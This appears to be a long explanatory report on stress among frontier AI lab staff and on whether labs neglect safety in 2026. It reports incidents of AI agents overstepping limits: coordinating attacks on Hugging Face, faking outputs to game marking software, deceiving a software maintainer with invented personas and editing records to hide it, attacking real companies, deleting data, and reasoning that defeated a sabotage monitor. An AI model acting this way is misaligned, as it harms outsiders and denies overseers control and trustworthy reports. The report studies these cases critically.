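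Some well-known statements are harder to classify. Hieu Pham wrote in February that he finally felt the existential threat of AI, which could have meant extinction or a world with nothing left for people to do. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, posted that he was "asking myself if things are moving too fast", but added that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) groups this post with Coxon's warning, although Clark was describing doubt, not dread or exhaustion. Axios reported in February that most people at these companies remained optimistic about steering the technology safely.

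Inside a frontier lab, fear for one's job and fear of catastrophe can have the same cause. An AI system that could take over a researcher's work would leave the researcher with less to do and bring recursive self-improvement closer. A researcher who saw this happening and lost sleep over it might not know which fear was responsible.

Few named employees have publicly complained of long hours. Ethan Perez of Anthropic came closest in July, when he wrote that safety teams had to sprint every few months. Exhaustion may be less newsworthy than fears of extinction, and people used to hard work may see no reason to mention it. AI researchers do face ordinary pressures. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) examines online discussions of the field's crowded and competitive conferences, and finds that 34.6% of the negative threads used terms such as "anxiety", "burnout" or "stress".

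Testers have also described being upset by particular images. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that they would remember one violent image for far too long, and that red-teaming "takes a deep emotional toll". Pendse and colleagues open their paper with this passage.

People outside the AI industry have similar worries. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are bringing anxieties about AI to therapy. An AI employee who sees a counsellor about the future of humanity may therefore have the same worry as someone who has never worked in the industry, though the employee is reminded of it more often during the day.

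### What might help

No published trial appears to have tested counselling, job rotation or lighter workloads among AI testers or researchers. The evidence on remedies is mostly people's own accounts of what helped them, and they may credit a counsellor or a holiday for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

All 67 people in Zhang's survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Its average usefulness rating was 3.9 out of 5, the same as for journaling and distracting activities, and below the 4.1 for disconnecting from work. Opinions varied a lot. One interviewee valued group therapy because colleagues turned out to have had the same experiences, while another called work therapy sessions a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems from outside work.

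Ordinary therapy may also be poorly suited to fear of catastrophe. Greenberg said that cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for a worry. This helps someone who takes an unanswered text to mean that a friend dislikes them. An AI researcher has probably spent years on the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, so weighing it again is unlikely to help. Greenberg thought it more useful to point out that constant alarm is bad for the body and the work, and that even Olympic athletes need rest.

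Job rotation makes the most sense where exposure causes the harm. Zhang's survey linked long stretches of work to poor sleep, which suggests that shorter sessions might help, though people who sleep badly may also take longer to finish their work. Rotation is difficult in a small organisation because a biologist can't easily swap with a cyber specialist. Ready-made or automated prompts might provide some of the same benefit by making testers feel less responsible for what the model produces.

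A lighter workload or more time before each launch should help people who are exhausted, and according to the demand-control model, so should a say over the schedule. These changes would do less for a tester who has watched a company release a model against their advice. That tester would probably gain more from a rule requiring the company to respond to the findings in writing, or from an independent body with the power to delay a release.

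## The incidents and test results that staff cite

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems or people during tests. These cases were recent when staff resigned or spoke out that September, and both Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton cited the attack on Hugging Face. The cases give strong reason to fear serious accidents, and the institute's cyber tests give strong reason to fear misuse. The reasons to fear human extinction are weaker, because extinction through loss of control would require AI systems that keep acting against people's wishes and that people cannot stop.

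### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the July attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on capture-the-flag challenges. Each agent had to reach hidden text by exploiting a specified software weakness, and they were supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

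The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking in. But they wrongly assumed that the marking software would check how they had obtained the text, so they tried to find out how the marking worked. METR concluded that this was the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

The agents organised themselves without being told to. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. Agents had faked outputs in about 7% of the records, though METR saw only small, obvious trials of this.

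The faking targeted the marking software. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the public could not use, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident is very strong evidence of accident risk, because large numbers of agents broke into a real company while trying to pass a test. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk, since the agents showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake and their campaign faded when many of their runs ended. Still, they persisted for days and coordinated on a large scale, and a system that escaped human control would need to do both.

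METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question that matters a great deal for the fear of extinction. OpenAI agreed the scope with the investigators and could remove confidential material from their report. METR says the cuts did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The scope also left out some incidents. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

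### The institute's own incident

The incident that the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August took place between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action.

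In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as is common in such tests. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its limits, but in others the agents had what they needed to solve it within those limits and still went outside them. The institute can't say how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were part of a fictional exercise.

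Safety researchers have long argued that deception might help a system achieve almost any goal, even if nobody asked it to deceive. The incident supports that argument, which is one of the main reasons people give for fearing extinction. But a careful volunteer was enough to stop the system in this case, and the incident doesn't show that a deceptive system could kill everyone.

The incident may have disturbed the institute's own staff more personally, because their test had put strangers at risk. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In April it had also reported on an agent in a sealed test environment, which the institute had tried to keep from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, which could unsettle even a tester who doesn't believe AI threatens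 human extinction.

### Claude on real systems

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and a fourth in early September. In all four, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that an outside partner had built. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
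| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it worked out that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it meant interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model carry on.

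The research model stopped its attack, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the case, which makes the original result less reassuring.

These findings are relevant to extinction risk mainly because of what they show about oversight. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. If people can't rely on a model's stated reasoning, they lose one of the best ways of noticing a more dangerous problem. However, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched about 481 million records and found no further case as severe.

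In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, both during evaluations and in the company's internal use. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. These cases are weak evidence of catastrophic risk, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to hacking exercises.

### Cyber results from April to December

Results on the institute's cyber ranges improved very quickly in 2026.

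| Reported | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | A newer version of Mythos | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy: a well-defended company | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs |

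AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the April result a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also reported that no model had solved Cooling Tower before the newer Mythos did.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of cyber task that a model can finish alone. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the expected growth over a year from about 2.8 times to almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

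Zero Energy was meant to take longer to solve. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find, but this one had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve the range. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

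The models faced no active defenders, their safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than the institute intended. Another test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that these conditions matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so alert security staff might still catch it.

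Constantin also reports that the institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model within about a week. The institute may have had longer for its other tests, but these dates fit the claim of tight schedules better than anything in its earlier publications. The test took place after the Financial Times story, so its schedule can't explain anyone's sick leave in the summer.

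AI models' cyber abilities support the fear of misuse most directly. A company's safeguards help only while people have to use its model through the company, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held, criminals could have gained roughly the cyber abilities that Mythos Preview had in April at some point between August and November.

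A hacker with such a model could shut down a hospital or steal a lot of money, but probably couldn't end humanity. Hacking matters to the argument about extinction because an AI system that escaped control would need to break into other computers to keep running, and models are now much better at breaking in.

### Biological and chemical risks

There is less published evidence on biological risks than on cyber risks. The institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell whether the people testing for biological risks have seen something worse than the public has.

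In its October study of protein models, AISI found that filtering the training data was effective and selective, but said that further training might undo it. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. AISI's other October study matters because developers gain less from restricting access to biological tools if coding agents can reliably rebuild them.

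Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had given some help with chemical weapons in tests where the models operated a computer through its ordinary screen and menus. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as saying that the models gave this help knowingly, but "in small ways".

The same is almost always true of anthrax, which was the subject of the test the New York Times watched. A chatbot that gives out a working recipe could help someone commit mass murder without making extinction more likely. The more extreme fear is of a new pathogen that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects. The tests that worried developers in 2025 were about models helping novices, which is far from a model designing such a pathogen.

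A person could deliberately use AI to cause a biological catastrophe, even if the AI had no goals of its own. A biologist at the institute might therefore be very frightened even if they thought talk of AI taking over was nonsense.

### From accidents to extinction

Anyone who predicts extinction from the summer's incidents has to assume that future systems will misbehave in similar ways with far greater abilities, and that people won't have learned to prevent it. The cyber results make the growth in ability easy to believe, but the evidence on behaviour is mixed.

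Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the exercise was a simulation, and results from a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

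By contrast, in simulations that the institute reported on 28 September, a different test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of the kind seen in July more often than the company's earlier models had. Depending on the company and the test, the results can therefore support either Josh Engels's view that AI was becoming less aligned or the executives' view that it was improving.

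Even steady improvement in how models behave might not make them safe enough. A model that misbehaves half as often but can do ten times as much damage is more dangerous, and companies now run so many agents that even rare failures will happen somewhere. But if this reasoning is right, more and worse accidents would come before any extinction, giving people a chance to react. Those who fear extinction doubt that the last accident would leave enough time to react.

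### What researchers estimate

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade and Engels's estimate of more than 20% for loss of control are well above 5%, the median answer in the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers similar questions in late 2023, and the median answer was again 5%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

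Both surveys predate agents that can break into a well-defended network, and no survey of comparable size conducted since the July incidents appears to have been published. Researchers may have become more worried since the surveys, or they may have grown used to the technology.

The answers also have no track record. A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts of a 10% chance of rain with what happened, but nobody can do that for extinction. Staff at frontier labs know more than most survey respondents about unreleased models, but many of them feared AI before they took their jobs, so their higher estimates may not come from anything they have seen at work.

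The surveys show that the fear isn't limited to a few exhausted employees. Thousands of researchers who weren't quitting their jobs put the chance of extinction at around 5%, a risk that would be intolerable in any other industry.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can fairly say that most of this evidence comes from unusual situations. Researchers switched off safeguards, set hacking tasks and, sometimes by mistake, made those tasks impossible. An ordinary user asking for help with a spreadsheet does not face comparable danger.

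But these situations are normal inside a frontier lab, where people routinely run unreleased models for long periods with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. After its own incident, the institute warned that harm may come from agents doing internal research as well as from misuse of public products. Hugging Face, the software maintainer and the companies whose systems Claude entered were all real.

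Some people suspect the developers of exaggerating for commercial reasons. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, after the summer's disclosures, commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' tools were. Anthropic's coming share sale made the suspicion somewhat more plausible, and the company had already been accused of the same thing in the spring over Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched that model on a range of cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

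The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. So Anthropic had a real advance to announce, but some of the alarm about it probably went too far.

Marketing is a much less convincing explanation for the incidents themselves. In July, Anthropic first described its model's attacks as operational failures, which a company trying to advertise through fear would be unlikely to do. Few customers want an agent that attacks the wrong company and deletes its records. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it accepted free computing and depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

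The AI Security Institute doesn't sell shares, but it does need funding, and alarming results may have helped its case for the extra £120 million it received in October. However, its August report described the institute's own mistakes at length, which would be unlikely if the aim were to win funding. GitHub, where the fake identities appeared, also confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

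Marketing doesn't explain the departures either. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticise the company. People don't usually give up or risk that much money to promote a former employer. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they believed what they said about extinction, but the case for sharing that belief still depends on the forecast that more capable systems will fail in the same ways and that nobody will be able to stop them.

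## Whether companies give safety too little attention

Most of the staff who resigned over safety said the companies were making disaster more likely by moving too fast and doing too little about the danger, not that AI was bound to end in disaster. Joe Benton said this of the whole industry in September 2026, and Jan Leike said much the same of OpenAI in 2024.

The companies' own documents support part of the charge. Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop training if it can't make its models safe enough, and none of the three companies appears to publish how much it spends on safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for weeks in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI reportedly cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind.

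### Staff and computing power

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. That could mean 10% or 40%. Even a precise figure might not show how much attention safety gets, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count that work as safety or as product development.

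In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received that much computing power, which fits Leike's complaint.

OpenAI reports that it now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools, at "significant compute cost". This monitoring also protects customers from an agent that deletes their files, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to pay for it. Leike's team instead studied how to control systems that didn't exist yet, which no customer was asking for. A company could spend a lot on monitoring and still neglect that research.

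### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. By September 2026 its releases were closer together. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more GPT-6 models about three weeks later, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. David Robinson complained about this pace in his essay. A company can test several models at once, so frequent releases don't prove that each test was short, but they leave less time to learn from one model before launching the next.

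Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. With the risk still uncertain, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it was still building models faster than anyone could measure how dangerous they were.

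In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The tests may have been thorough, but outsiders couldn't check them during that time, when people were already using the model.

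### Anthropic's promise to stop

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. If abilities advanced faster than safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

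The company did act on the policy in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards, including filters against chemical and biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy was the first of its kind, and such policies have since influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. It gave three main reasons:

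- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate was hostile to regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

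Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development, but only of models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one has good safety measures and that its own are worse.

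Neither situation is the one Jacob Coxon described, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic would have no firm duty to wait. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, but the policy now states only that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which staff can't hold it to.

The threshold has also become harder to interpret. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not count as crossing it if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This sounds close to the policy's definition of roughly doubling the rate of progress. If Anthropic decided the threshold had been crossed, outsiders could see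 whether the remaining promises had any effect.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who pushed for it inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

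Anthropic doesn't appear to have trained a model in violation of its old promise. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen. So it withdrew the promise openly, before keeping it meant falling behind. But the promise was valuable mainly because it would still apply in that situation. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the promise could reasonably feel that the company had changed the terms. The decision also makes Shaya Zarkesh's complaint about the company's reluctance to fall behind easier to believe.

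OpenAI has a similar exception. Since April 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | Longer; the main run restarted on 28 August |
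| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks, until early September |
| Anthropic | Some high-risk training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | About a month |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a recent model | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the company's two-week pause after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter rules but held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

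OpenAI delayed Astra's release for a separate reason. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed that the model had them. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days.

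OpenAI delayed its most important product because of a test result rather than a scandal, which is fairly good evidence that its framework affects what it does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab delaying a model because of cyber concerns.

Anthropic's pause became public at the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described changes it had made since its own summer incidents, which it blamed partly on a failure of operational security. Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety rules were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The pause lasted several weeks, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных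 действий моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), which adds that the company installed a classifier that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and hands control to a person. *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (The News International, 2026) reports that outside cyber tests had also resumed under new safeguards by 1 September.

The pre-training delay is a separate matter. Anthropic mentioned it in November, when employees' doubts about unreleased models became public. Amodei disclosed a training delay a few days later, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

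These pauses delayed the companies while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. They were also short, and the training pauses came after models had already attacked outsiders. Nolan reported that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. This was probably the run it described as restarting that day. The staff who left could fairly say that OpenAI had improved its security and then gone back to racing. OpenAI could answer that a pause should work this way, since it had stopped to fix a problem and had fixed it.

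There appears to be no public record of a comparable pause at Google DeepMind. The company also doesn't seem to have disclosed an incident as serious as those at the other two companies, so it may have had less reason to pause.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Reports that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra appeared by 29 September, a week after the Financial Times story about stress. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), citing The New York Times, writes in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model was cancelled because it did not meet safety standards.

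Both articles rely on newspaper reports, so the evidence for the cancellation is weaker than the evidence for the summer pauses, which OpenAI itself described. If the reports are right, the cancellation is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts products first, because OpenAI gave up a better product while Anthropic and Google were competing for the same customers.

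The case also gives the staff who left reason to worry. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model at the start of September, and within the month it had a successor that was too deceptive to release. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed its public releases only by weeks. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the danger of using a model inside the company.

### The argument from competition

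The companies' main defence is that a careful developer who stops alone makes the world less safe. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. In June it also argued that a pause by one lab would only change who leads. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped.

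There is a lot of truth in this, since OpenAI and Google would presumably have carried on if Anthropic had closed in 2025. But every company that considers itself more careful than the rest can use the argument equally well, as Coxon and Jeff Wu objected. It also gives a company no reason ever to stop, however dangerous its models become, as long as one rival is worse.

The companies would face financial pressure to move ahead even if their rivals were careful. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. Executives who blame competitors for the pace may be partly right, but they may be responding mostly to investors.

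The summer pauses are a small test of the argument. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and then released one of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic stopped some for several weeks and remained among the leaders. A company can evidently pause some training for weeks without an agreement and stay competitive. No company has tried a delay of a year, which would be a different matter.

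### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

Companies also argue that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without having it. Amodei makes a version of this argument to explain why he opposed slowing down in 2023. He says models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

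He then wrote that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI and what can go wrong. If so, researchers already have plenty to study, and the argument is no longer a reason to build stronger models quickly. Amodei roughly agrees, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Benton and Josh Engels have moved to METR, which tests AI models but does not train them. METR still depends on others to build the models it tests, but the move shows that safety researchers can study advanced AI without working for a company that is racing to build it.

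### Whether stronger models behave better

OpenAI has published figures to support the claim that more capable models are often better behaved. After the Hugging Face attack, it took the hardest tasks from the same hacking exercise and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

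These are large improvements. But OpenAI designed the tests and trained the model, and it had focused on getting Astra to respect such restrictions. It also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show, and that Astra had become harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Soon afterwards, the AI Security Institute's own simulations suggested the opposite of OpenAI's tests.

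Engels said AI was becoming less aligned, but the OpenAI figures contradict this for at least some kinds of misbehaviour. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a more modest conclusion, that more capable models don't automatically behave better, so a company has to check each one and be willing to discard it.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI's capabilities, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one in that attack could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

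Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic boss's call for an AI slowdown, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing the companies to go faster.

Amodei was careful to say that he did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

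1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This doesn't directly slow anything down, but it would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

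By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The White House had also advocated similar measures across the industry and taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After Claude took unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also briefed the White House and notified the government agencies whose sites were involved, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026).

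The September alarm led to some changes in oversight, but an agreement between companies to slow down was still only a proposal in early December.

### The November proposals

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require frontier companies to have risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards these principles, which it hoped "to formalize over time".

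Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but doubts that a short slowdown would be enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, so this is close to a reply from staff who quit. Lifland and colleagues think it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They favor pausing AI research as soon as possible, using the time to negotiate with China, and resuming as slowly as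 is safe if the talks fail.

Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If another year or two of research would solve most of the problem, Amodei's plan looks sensible, and a long pause would delay cures for diseases for little benefit. If it would take decades, a 90-day wait between models would hardly help. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about this instead of arguing for it.

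Critics gained another reason for doubt in October, when a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company's private lobbying is usually better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's essays, though Anthropic said it would rewrite the disputed wording.

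OpenAI made a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They proposed to measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also published Anthropic's figures on it and offered to work together, so the companies were at least discussing how a limit might work.

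### Outside reviewers and support for staff

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Under its policy, outside reviewers of these reports must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of giving them a report. But reviewers can't block a release, and when Anthropic introduced the system in February, its models were not yet capable enough to require a review.

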